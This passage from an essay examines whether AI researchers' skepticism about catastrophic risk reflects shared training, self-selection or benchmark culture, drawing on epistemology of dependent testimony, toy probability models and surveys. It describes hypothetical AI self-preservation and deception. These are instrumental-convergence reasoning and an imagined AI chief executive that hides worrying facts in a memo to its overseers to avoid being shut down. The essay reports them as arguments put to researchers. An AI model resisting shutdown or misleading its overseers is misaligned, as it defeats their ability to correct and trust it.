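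They illustrate shared evidence with an example. Someone thinks a storm tomorrow is as likely as not. Weather reports are right 80 per cent of the time, and her friends Alex and Jessie don't always pass them on accurately. When Alex predicts a storm, her confidence should rise to 68 per cent. When Jessie does too, it should rise to 82 per cent if they read different weather reports, but only to 76 per cent if they read the same one. Jessie's prediction still adds something in the second case because it makes it more likely that Alex read the report properly. But even if a thousand more friends had read that report and agreed, her confidence could never exceed 80 per cent, since the report itself is wrong one time in five.

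People seem to understand that agreement is worth less when it comes from a shared source, but not to apply this. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire for an insurance company. One expert had already called it arson. Participants generally preferred to hear next from an expert who hadn't seen that report over one who had. Yet when they read the two experts' conclusions, they changed their minds by about the same amount for each. The design may be partly responsible, because everyone read both reports and had to imagine not having read one of them. Still, if readers of a survey behave the same way, they could know that AI researchers have a common background and yet treat each researcher's opinion as independent evidence.

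In a less familiar kind of dependence, two people make the same mistake less often than independent people would. If Beth and Chad are each always strong where the other is weak, they may hardly ever agree on a wrong answer, and Barnett notes that their agreement is then worth more than that of two independent judges. Skepticism shared by machine learning researchers and people whose training gave them quite different blind spots would be stronger evidence than skepticism from the same number of people in machine learning alone.

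### Objections from Lackey and Coady

In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejected the claim that completely dependent opinions add nothing. As Barnett reports her argument, Chad might have relied on Beth in either of two ways. He might have done so critically, by checking her working or satisfying himself that she is good at logic. His agreement would then add some support, because an answer is more likely to be right if someone has checked it or vetted its source. Or he might merely have parroted her. His opinion would then add nothing, but only because he is irrational and would have copied anything she wrote. He isn't her epistemic peer, meaning someone with equally good evidence and equal ability to assess it, so we can explain why his opinion is worthless without any principle about dependence.

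A defender of practitioners should find this attractive. Researchers who take a view from their supervisors seldom repeat it uncritically. They know a lot about the subject and usually have good reason to trust the people who taught them. Lackey makes a related point about partial dependence. Alves and Posselt illustrate it with two experts who separately read the same new book and believe what it claims. Each uses her own expertise to assess the book, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from one.

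Barnett accepts most of these verdicts but denies that they count against him. If Chad checks Beth's answers but never changes one, his checking makes no difference, and we could still have predicted that they would agree. If he catches half of her mistakes, we couldn't have been certain that they would agree, so his agreement adds some evidence. Suppose again that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad never changes a right answer. Out of twelve answers, on average, Beth gets ten right, which Chad accepts, and two wrong, of which he misses one. They therefore agree on eleven answers, and ten of those, or 91 per cent, are right. That is more than with a copyist but less than with an independent judge.

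Vetting is a little harder. If we don't know what Chad thinks of Beth's abilities, we learn something when he copies her, because it suggests that he thinks well of them. If we already know that he does, his copying adds nothing. In that case, we would have just as much reason to trust Beth's answer if he fell ill and missed the exam.

The chicken-sexer case is a convincing reply to Lackey's claim that parroted opinions are worthless only because the people parroting them are irrational. The users of the strut rule are all rational and equally reliable, and they all have good evidence for the rule, yet the agreement of a million of them is worth no more than the opinion of one.

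Lackey's distinction is still useful for judging real people. If a practitioner took her view from colleagues, it matters whether she would have rejected a bad one. Barnett similarly considers a case in which Beth's argument persuades Chad, and asks how likely that was if the argument was good and how likely if it was bad. If Krueger's recollections are accurate, many researchers had done little checking.

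In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) criticises Goldman's version of the principle. He agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but says that non-independent opinions can sometimes add support. He argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. Rumours do look like a doubtful case, because people often don't repeat a story they find absurd, so the fact that it has spread is some evidence that it isn't absurd. Barnett could agree, since we couldn't have been certain that each hearer would pass the story on.

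Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but he draws on economists' work on information cascades to find some truth in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people choose in turn and can see what others chose before them. After a few matching choices, it can be reasonable for the next person to follow the crowd even if her own evidence points the other way. Everyone after her is in the same position, so these later choices reveal nothing about the choosers' evidence. A student who joins a laboratory where nobody seems worried about AI might reasonably set her own worry aside, and the next student will then see one more person who isn't worried.

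### Ten unanimous skeptics

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared source can matter. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The claim here is that the risk is low.

Suppose an independent judge will be skeptical with probability 0.8 if the risk is low and 0.4 if it is high. One skeptic gives a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of low risk. If ten independent judges are all skeptical, the ratio is 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should then be 99.9 per cent confident that the risk is low.

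Now add a 0.3 chance that the judges' culture makes all of them skeptical whatever the truth. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. The probability that *n* judges are all skeptical becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ if the risk is low, and

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4ⁿ if the risk is high.

For ten judges, these come to about 0.375 and 0.300, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, which is less than the 1.48 for a single skeptic under the same suspicion.

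| Skeptics, all agreeing | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 0.3 chance of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.03 |

The ratio peaks at three skeptics and then falls towards 1, the value at which their agreement is no evidence about the risk. It falls because unanimity also makes it more likely that the culture is at work, in which case the judges' opinions have no bearing on the risk. For someone who started at even odds about the risk, the chance that the culture is at work is 42 per cent after one skeptic and 89 per cent after ten.

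If nine judges are skeptical and one is worried, they must have judged independently, because nobody dissents under total influence. The nine give 512 to 1 in favour of low risk and the dissenter gives 3 to 1 against it, which leaves about 171 to 1. Her opinion is evidence that the risk is high, but her dissent greatly strengthens the overall case that it is low, because it shows that the other nine were free to disagree. Even a vote of seven to three gives 4.7 to 1, which is stronger evidence for low risk than a unanimous vote.

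The surveys show that practitioners are far from unanimous, but a shared culture may still make skepticism more likely without making everyone a skeptic. The toy model leaves this possibility out. Suppose that, with the same 0.3 chance, the culture makes each judge skeptical with probability 0.95 whatever the truth. A dissenter then no longer rules out the culture's influence and so provides much less reassurance: nine skeptics out of ten now give about 3 to 1 instead of 171 to 1. Nobody knows how strong this influence is in machine learning.

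The model also assumes that the culture operates "whatever the truth", which amounts to assuming premise (P), that the common causes would have produced much the same skepticism even if the risk were large. Suppose instead that the culture, like the strut rule, leads everyone to the right verdict nine times in ten. With the same 0.3 chance that it is at work, ten unanimous skeptics now give about 11.5 to 1 in favor of their verdict. Their judgments are still heavily dependent, but their agreement is useful evidence. We therefore can't use the calculation to determine whether practitioners' shared training is a source of bias or of knowledge.

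Real practitioners also talk to one another, which is hard to model. Pilditch and colleagues extend their storm example by adding Danny, who has heard from Alex and Jessie and passes on his own conclusion. If we hear only from Danny, it still matters whether Alex and Jessie read the same weather report, but how much it matters depends on how Danny combined what they told him. The standard Bayesian method requires us to specify that ourselves. A survey respondent who has spent years among colleagues is in Danny's position. Her answer partly reflects their views, and probably nobody, including her, knows how much.

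### How many judgments a thousand people make

The loss from a shared source is simpler to describe when people give numerical estimates. Suppose each person's error is the sum of a shared part, the same for everyone, and a personal part, independent of everyone else's. The error correlation ρ is the shared part's fraction of the total variance, where variance is the average squared size of an error. It ranges from 0, when people's errors are unrelated, to 1, when everyone makes the same error.

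Averaging many answers makes the personal errors largely cancel, but it leaves the shared error untouched. With *n* people, the variance of the average's error is

total variance × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

For *m* independent people it would be the total variance divided by *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

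However large *n* becomes, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

| People | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.1 between two colleagues' opinions would be hard to notice, yet at that level a thousand people's opinions count as only about ten independent ones. With the same correlation, the 1,489 researchers who answered AI Impacts' questions about extinction would also count as about ten. This is a rough guide because the formula applies to averages and assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated. AI Impacts' headline figure is a median, and some researchers have much more in common than others.

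We can't estimate ρ from the survey alone. A shared error shifts every answer by the same amount, so the spread of answers depends only on the respondents' personal errors. Suppose that a thousand researchers estimate the year in which some technology will arrive, and that their answers typically lie about ten years from the group's average. That average will typically be wrong by about four months if they share no error, but by about ten years if they also share an error of typically ten years. The spread of answers could be the same in both cases, and a statistician would report the same narrow margin of error.

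Wide disagreement is not reassuring either. If the personal errors were typically 30 years instead of ten, ρ would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the effective number of forecasters would rise from two to about ten, but only because each forecaster would be less accurate. The average would still be wrong by about ten years.

Measuring the shared part of people's errors requires comparing their answers with the truth, preferably on many questions. Practitioners' past forecasts about AI offer some material for this, but there is none for extinction.

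Climate scientists have a similar problem. As Pilditch and colleagues mention, current climate models share components, so agreement among them may partly reflect what they have in common. To illustrate the formula with hypothetical numbers, if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.1, thirty models would count as about eight independent ones, and at 0.3 they would count as about three. But climate scientists can run their models over past decades, compare the results with the recorded climate, and look for errors that several models share. No one can check practitioners' judgments about catastrophic AI risk this way, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

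As with the chemists and their textbooks, a low effective number would not make the models' agreement poor evidence. A modeller who left out well-tested physics to be more independent would produce a worse model. The effective number measures how much a crowd improves on one of its members, not how good that member is. A bystander should still be 90 per cent confident that the millions of chicken-sexers are right, even though they count as one. She would learn nothing about the bird from a thousand independent people who judged chickens no better than chance.

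## Training, and who enters the profession

If practitioners share an error about catastrophic risk, they may well have learned it as students. In Barnett's example, classmates who share a teacher tend to get the same problems wrong. Practitioners had many teachers, but those teachers may have left out much the same questions.

Students can come to share a doubt that no one argued for because their courses left a question out. Krueger's five-minute lecture gave students a false verdict on neural networks, whereas a course that never mentions loss of control teaches nothing false about it. But a student who finishes a doctorate without meeting the problem may conclude that serious people don't work on it. Similarly, in software security, *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) cites earlier research which found that unsafe functions were common in code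 by students of computer systems, while their textbooks seldom mentioned the danger. Most of these students have probably never considered whether the functions are safe, but if a pollster asked, many might say yes, and their answers would look like a consensus.

### What courses include

Studies of AI teaching show only part of what students miss. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) gives an example from CS2023, a set of computer science curriculum guidelines, under which students should be able to design a state space for a puzzle by describing its possible positions and the moves that connect them. A teacher can mark an exercise like that. The same study cites a 2024 master's thesis on 80 research-active American universities, which found that the universities most commonly offered three AI courses. A lecturer with so little time has good reason to leave out a danger that nobody has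 yet observed, even if she takes it seriously.

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), ethics, including security, safety, accountability and explainability, made up 14 per cent of the curriculum on average in specialised AI programmes in the European Union. Because the category was so broad, a student could have completed the ethics teaching without encountering the idea that people might lose control of an AI.

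Teachers who wanted to add ethics to a technical curriculum also had to convince students that it belonged there. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) offered case studies and advice to lecturers unsure how to raise ethical questions. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes an attempt to teach ethics within ordinary computer science courses. The University of Amsterdam made a course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency compulsory for its master's students in AI. Its teachers explain in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) that they wanted to avoid the feeling that the course was a "distraction from the real material", so they evidently expected students to arrive with firm ideas about what an AI degree should cover.

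Newer courses deal more with the hazards of current systems. *An Experience Report* describes an activity in which students inspect add-on "skills" for AI agents and decide whether to authorise them. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) covers 12 courses with public learning objectives. Six aim to teach best practices for using AI, two aim to teach students to analyse its ethics, and two aim to teach them when to trust it. None of the objectives mentions extinction, which is unsurprising for courses on writing software with AI. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) examines whether teachers connect societal harms to the technical mechanisms behind them, but the study is unfinished and has so far looked closely at only some of its 16 courses. None of these studies measures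 how many machine learning students hear the case for catastrophic risk, and teaching introduced in 2026 can't explain the answers that researchers gave to earlier surveys.

Students also learn which topics to take seriously from what senior researchers discuss. In May 2023 Sara Hooker, then head of the non-profit laboratory Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at that month's International Conference on Learning Representations. The few researchers who raised it there said they felt marginalised. Hooker was arguing that the public debate exaggerated the field's concern, but a doctoral student at the conference could easily have concluded that raising the subject would hurt their standing.

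Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* that by December 2025, many scientists at NeurIPS, another leading conference, were thinking about AI doom. Impressions of two conferences aren't enough to establish a trend. But if both are roughly right, the subject's standing changed in under three years, much faster than universities could have replaced one generation of researchers with another. That would mean practitioners' training did not permanently fix their attitudes.

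### What Field's respondents knew

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looks more directly at whether researchers know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey.

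Respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning terms, which Field took from Stanford courses, and four AI safety terms, which came from reviews of the safety literature. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, an AI told to cure a disease and an AI told to maximise a company's profits would both have a reason to prevent anyone from switching them off, because they would then fail at their tasks, although nobody gave either of them the goal of surviving. The idea matters to the case for catastrophic risk because it explains how a system with a harmless goal could come to resist its operators.

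Field's abstract mistakenly states that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16 per cent knew a little about it. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, and the true share is higher if anyone chose "heard of it".

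Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of belief. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. The other, the "uncontrollable agent" perspective, is that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

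These are clusters of statements, and they could appear even if the profession isn't divided into two camps. Among respondents, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements. The two answers can be consistent, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it. On another question, 42 per cent expressed the milder kind of risk skepticism, agreeing that general AI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

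Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" tended to be less likely to call catastrophic risk overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. If all 111 respondents answered both questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.40 to −0.05. Field suggests that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

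### Does unfamiliarity cause skepticism?

A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. Field reports that 9.3 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. No whole number of people out of 111 gives that percentage, but all the occupational percentages fit a total of 86, which would include eight safety researchers. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else.

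Suppose that these seven averaged 3.5 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence and the other 79 averaged 1.1. Suppose also that among the 79 there was no connection at all between familiarity and skepticism. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about

0.081 × 0.919 × 2.4 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.20

The first two numbers are the two groups' shares of the sample, and the next two are the differences between their averages. The divisor is the product of the two sets of answers' standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. The result is rough because the familiarity figures are guesses that fit Field's percentages. But it is close enough to −0.23 that the survey can't establish a link between familiarity and concern among ordinary practitioners.

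Even a strong correlation between knowing the vocabulary and finding the danger plausible would not show which causes the other. People who find the danger plausible are more likely than people who find it silly to look for articles about it and learn the vocabulary there. Similarly, astrologers know the term "Saturn return" much better than astronomers do, but nobody would attribute astronomers' skepticism about astrology to not having read enough about it.

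Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. Among Field's respondents, 43 per cent had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what many practitioners do at work. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, though 63 per cent had at most heard of the technical term for the reasoning behind that prediction.

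Field's survey included an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Respondents rated the statements, read a short text assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts were an excerpt from Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a control, a WIRED article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not show that the texts had a significant effect.

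The texts had less effect than they should have if ignorance of the arguments explained the skepticism, but the test was weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also very little compared with years of training.

### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, gave practitioners longer to consider the arguments in interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were selected at random from submissions to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five came from outside recommendations. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which covers 11 of the conversations, Gates describes emailing researchers without an introduction, paying them to take part, and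 talking to them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. Gates laid out reasons for concern about advanced AI and asked what they thought.

Gates put to researchers the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the argument valid, while 40 responded without doing so. Gates also asked them to imagine an AI chief executive that notices its plans failing because people keep shutting it down. If the AI needs human approval for its decisions, it might send its overseers a memo that leaves out whatever would worry them. This second argument is a version of instrumental convergence, and 55 researchers called it valid at some point, while 36 responded without doing so.

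The same objections came up repeatedly. Some researchers expected the field to solve alignment as a normal part of developing AI, or thought tests would catch failures before anyone released a system. Others said that designers would not specify a dangerous objective, that people would supervise the system, that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that humans aren't aligned with one another either. Seventeen considered misuse by people a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

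Several of these are engineers' objections, which treat advanced AI as a product that its makers will test and repair like any other, as one would expect from people with a common technical training. But engineers learned to rely on testing because it usually works, so their training could as easily inform them here as mislead them. Field later used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and drew the nine survey statements from them, so the survey can't independently confirm which objections are common.

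The interviews test the ignorance explanation better than Field's correlation does, because Gates recorded whether people had already heard of the subject. About 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who found the first argument valid, 30 had not heard of alignment, so many practitioners found the argument convincing more or less on first hearing. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept it. But 40 others heard the argument and were not persuaded, so ignorance can't account for all the doubt.

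These numbers probably overstate how many researchers accepted the argument. Gates's team counted anyone who ever said it was valid, even if they also raised objections, and some people may have agreed out of politeness to an interviewer who was paying them. Five to six months later, 42 of 82 researchers reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new in their work as a result. Those who had not accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect, so a lasting effect did not necessarily mean that the interview had persuaded them.

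Gates also asked researchers what attitudes they would like their colleagues to have. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. A student surrounded by such researchers might rarely hear them mention this concern and assume they didn't have it.

If training shapes opinion, researchers with different training should disagree. In Gates's sample, 57 per cent of the 19 computer vision researchers never accepted the first argument, compared with 30 per cent of the 19 who worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Such systems sometimes earn the reward in ways nobody wanted, so these researchers may have seen something like what the argument describes. The groups are small, and the pattern depends on how people are assigned to fields. Deep learning researchers looked fairly skeptical when Gates's team classified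 people by their own descriptions of their work, but not when it used their online profiles.

Training leaves a lot of room for disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Agreement without anyone changing their mind

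The computer vision researchers may already have been less worried about catastrophic AI risk when they began studying computer vision. This would be sorting, in which a group comes to agree because people with a given view enter, stay or leave, without anyone changing their mind.

Career choices can make machine learning researchers less worried about AI, as a group, than the students they were drawn from, even if training changes no one's views. Suppose 300 of 1,000 computer science students think AI is dangerous. If one in ten of the worried students and two in ten of the others go into machine learning, the profession gains 30 worried recruits and 140 unworried ones, so the worried share falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. If ten of the 30 then move into AI safety, and a pollster counts safety researchers separately, the worried share falls to 12.5 per cent.

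Field reported safety researchers as a separate group, and they differed greatly from academics. People who leave altogether, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, may disappear from later samples. Sorting can also work in the opposite direction, since some people join AI companies because they want to make the systems safer.

Training and sorting require different corrections. If practitioners learned their doubts from the same courses, the thousandth skeptic adds almost no evidence beyond the first few. If skeptics were instead more likely to enter the field, each may have reached her opinion independently, but the majority is still misleading because many of the people who disagreed went into other work. Correcting for this requires counting those people too. Adding only the safety researchers would not be enough, because they are also a product of sorting, and the count would still omit students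 who considered the danger and chose unrelated careers such as accounting.

### Philosophers of religion

Specialists in the philosophy of religion tend to disagree with other philosophers about whether God exists. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23 per cent of those invited. Of these respondents, 66.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards atheism and 18.9 per cent theism. In the first such survey, in 2009, 70 of the 101 specialists in the philosophy of religion (69 per cent) accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 225 of the other 1,702 respondents (13 per cent).

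The specialists presumably know the arguments about God best, so a believer might claim that their opinions are the ones that count. The blog post *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues along these lines that people give the atheist majority too much weight. Yampolskiy similarly says that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety. In both cases, it matters whether the specialists reached their view by studying the subject or chose to study the subject because they already held the view.

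The theist majority among philosophers of religion seems to come largely from who enters the field. According to Skeptic Ink, a blog network, most were theists when they started, and more of them have since moved towards atheism or agnosticism than towards theism. If so, studying the subject slightly reduced that majority. A group's training can therefore push its members away from the opinion the group is known for. Likewise, most machine learning researchers could be skeptical of catastrophic AI risk even if their training makes people more worried about it.

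Even in philosophy of religion, sorting doesn't fully explain specialists' views. Helen De Cruz, a philosopher who asked people to rate arguments for and against God's existence, first attributed the specialists' different ratings mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour arguments for what one already believes. A finer analysis persuaded her that specialising in the subject also made a difference, according to First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012). De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, later asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed since. She warns that people can't identify everything that influenced them, and that philosophers like to think of themselves as guided by argument.

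The comparison works less well for older practitioners. Religious belief is an obvious reason to study the philosophy of religion, but few people who began a machine learning doctorate in 2005 can have had any opinion about extinction by AI. De Cruz cites a case that may be closer to theirs. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, whereas most Harvard students rejected it. Hardly any of them can have chosen a university for its position on that question, so the teaching is the more likely cause. Self-selection probably matters more for students who applied after 2023, when newspapers were covering extinction by AI.

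### Telling training from sorting

To separate the two, researchers would have to question students before their first machine learning course and then follow all of them for years, including those who never enter the field and those who leave it. The difference between practitioners' average level of worry now and the average among all the students at the start would then divide exactly into three parts:

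(entrants at start − all students at start) + (entrants now − entrants at start) + (stayers now − entrants now)

The first part measures who enters, the second how far entrants changed their minds, and the third who leaves. "Entrants now" includes people who have since left, so a survey of current practitioners can't supply the figures. The second part would also reflect other events in the meantime, such as alarming news about AI, so it would have to be compared with the change among students who never entered the field.

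Existing surveys don't follow individuals in this way. AI Impacts has asked similar questions since 2016, but it surveys people who have published recently, so the median could rise because respondents changed their minds or because new authors joined the sample. Bourget and Chalmers's surveys of philosophers have the same problem. Their 2020 survey included a group of departments chosen for comparison with the 2009 group, which shows how opinion in such departments has moved, but the philosophers in them are not all the same people.

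An experiment could better isolate the effect of teaching. A university adding a session on catastrophic risk to a compulsory course could randomly assign students to take it this year or next, then survey both groups about the risk after the first group's session and before the second's. When the *Embedded EthiCS* team evaluated its pilot, it asked students whether the guest lecture was interesting and relevant and had helped them think more clearly. Asking what students believed before the lecture and a year after it would have revealed more about whether a course can create or remove a shared doubt.

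## Benchmarks and the demand for measurable evidence

Machine learning researchers who never heard about loss of control in a lecture have little professional reason to learn about it at work. They earn recognition largely by improving scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare systems. After ten years of settling questions this way, a researcher may come to distrust claims that benchmarks can't settle, such as the claim that a future AI system will escape human control.

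### From a dataset to a career

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of AI research, describes a working cycle in the field.

1. Someone publishes a dataset with the right answers attached. A famous one, MNIST, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits, each with a label giving the digit. Some of the images are for training programs and the rest are for testing them.
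2. Researchers train their programs on the training images, run them on the test images and count the mistakes.
3. A public leaderboard ranks the programs by score.
4. Whoever comes top writes a paper, with her score in bold in a table. Over time, a top score became a necessary condition, though not a sufficient one, for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences.
5. The paper helps her career. The next researcher starts from the winning program, because a small improvement to it is the safest way to get a paper of her own.

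Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmark winners also gain downloads, citations and public trust. These rewards increasingly go to laboratories with industry funding because competitive systems are so expensive to build.

When programs get nearly everything right, researchers move on to a harder dataset. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which is 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test images. If the test images are independent random draws from some larger population, there are enough of them, and nobody used them for training, we can expect about 13 mistakes in every 10,000 further images from that population. The score doesn't show that the program can read a doctor's handwriting. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such a conclusion needs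 extra assumptions, which need their own evidence.

### How a contest settled an argument

Until the 1980s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, gave leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. The laboratories disagreed about what intelligence was and had no common way to compare their programs. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, DARPA's managers lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on how nervous the speakers looked.

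In 1985 one of these managers, Allen Sears, had a small budget for speech recognition and proposed a contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings that were new to it, the team with the most correct words would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University used hand-written rules, while the company BBN used a statistical model, a type that linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The next year five more teams were invited, and the statistical approach beat the rules decisively.

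Counting correct words is a crude measure, but it settled a dispute that years of debate had not. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition had a similar effect. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning had carried a stigma and it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. Krueger's five-minute lecture had passed on the same stigma.

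Twice, a contest let an unfashionable minority show that many experts were wrong, and the field changed course within a few years. These episodes don't fit a simple picture in which machine learning culture enforces agreement. Benchmarks can correct errors that researchers share, but only on questions that somebody has turned into a contest, so a shared error about catastrophic risk could last much longer.

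Koch and Peterson themselves emphasise the drawbacks of the system. They call AI research an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single very productive crop. Their evidence comes from archives, 45 interviews, and 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, which they searched for keywords from five approaches to AI. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while publications on the other approaches stayed roughly level in a rapidly growing field. They attribute this partly to career incentives and partly to large datasets, faster chips and money from companies such as Google and Facebook.

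The counts can't separate these causes, and deep learning may have spread mainly because it worked better. They also don't measure opinions about danger, and the surveys show that people who build neural networks disagree about whether the technology will kill them. The study is good evidence that researchers share a way of judging methods, but it doesn't show whether they judge risks in the same way.

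*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) gives a much more favourable account of the same habits. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, credits the field's rapid progress to three practices: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on a common task with a public score. In his view all three are needed. In the Netflix Challenge, for example, teams competed on shared data but didn't generally share their code, so other researchers couldn't build on it. With all three in place, a researcher can hear about a result, rerun the experiment within minutes and try to improve on it. Thousands of people doing this at once produce a rapid series of small gains.

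Donoho suggests that other methods might have produced many of the same advances if deep learning had never taken off. That is hard to check because computing power grew enormously over the same years. But Donoho agrees with Koch and Peterson that shared tasks made the field advance much faster, so practitioners have good reason to value these tasks.

### A claim with no score

Donoho's description of how researchers now talk connects this habit to catastrophic risk. A typical paper uses public code and reports how a program performs on a public dataset by a stated measure. Scientists used to put much more effort into reasoning about what would happen under conditions they couldn't create. Donoho observes that younger researchers find such thought experiments "a big turn-off".

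The best-known arguments for catastrophic risk are thought experiments of this kind. In one that Gates described to researchers, an AI chief executive misleads its overseers so that they won't shut it down. This argument can't be scored in Donoho's format, because nobody has built the program, the dataset doesn't exist, and there is no agreed measure of success. A doctoral student can't easily turn it into a paper, so she works on something else, and her colleagues don't hear about it from her. A laboratory can stop discussing an idea this way without anyone having judged it false.

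Donoho is himself a skeptic about catastrophic risk. He calls talk of "AI Doom" a misleading story and objects that the supposed chain of events leading to destruction has vague links. The objection is reasonable, but it rests on argument rather than measurement. So does his main thesis, that progress would have been far slower without the three practices, because nobody can observe a world without them. Even someone who admires the new format therefore has to reason outside it when the question is large enough.

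Mathematical theory offers researchers a route to acceptance besides benchmarks. In *Position*, a paper arguing that machine learning should judge ideas by the behaviour they predict, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) distinguishes benchmark-driven engineering from mathematical theory about simplified systems. Both count as serious research, and Diaz-Rodriguez complains that together they crowd out explanations of how modern systems work. A researcher worried about loss of control could therefore try to prove a theorem about an idealised agent, but critics could object that real systems are different.

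An argument over theory in 2017 shows that researchers can see the limits of a kind of evidence they favour. Accepting an award at the NeurIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. Yann LeCun was furious and, according to Koch and Peterson, replied that sticking to methods one can analyse when others work better is like looking under a street light for car keys lost elsewhere. LeCun, one of the best-known skeptics about catastrophic risk, was defending experiment against theory, but his comparison also applies to anyone who looks for dangers only where a benchmark already exists.

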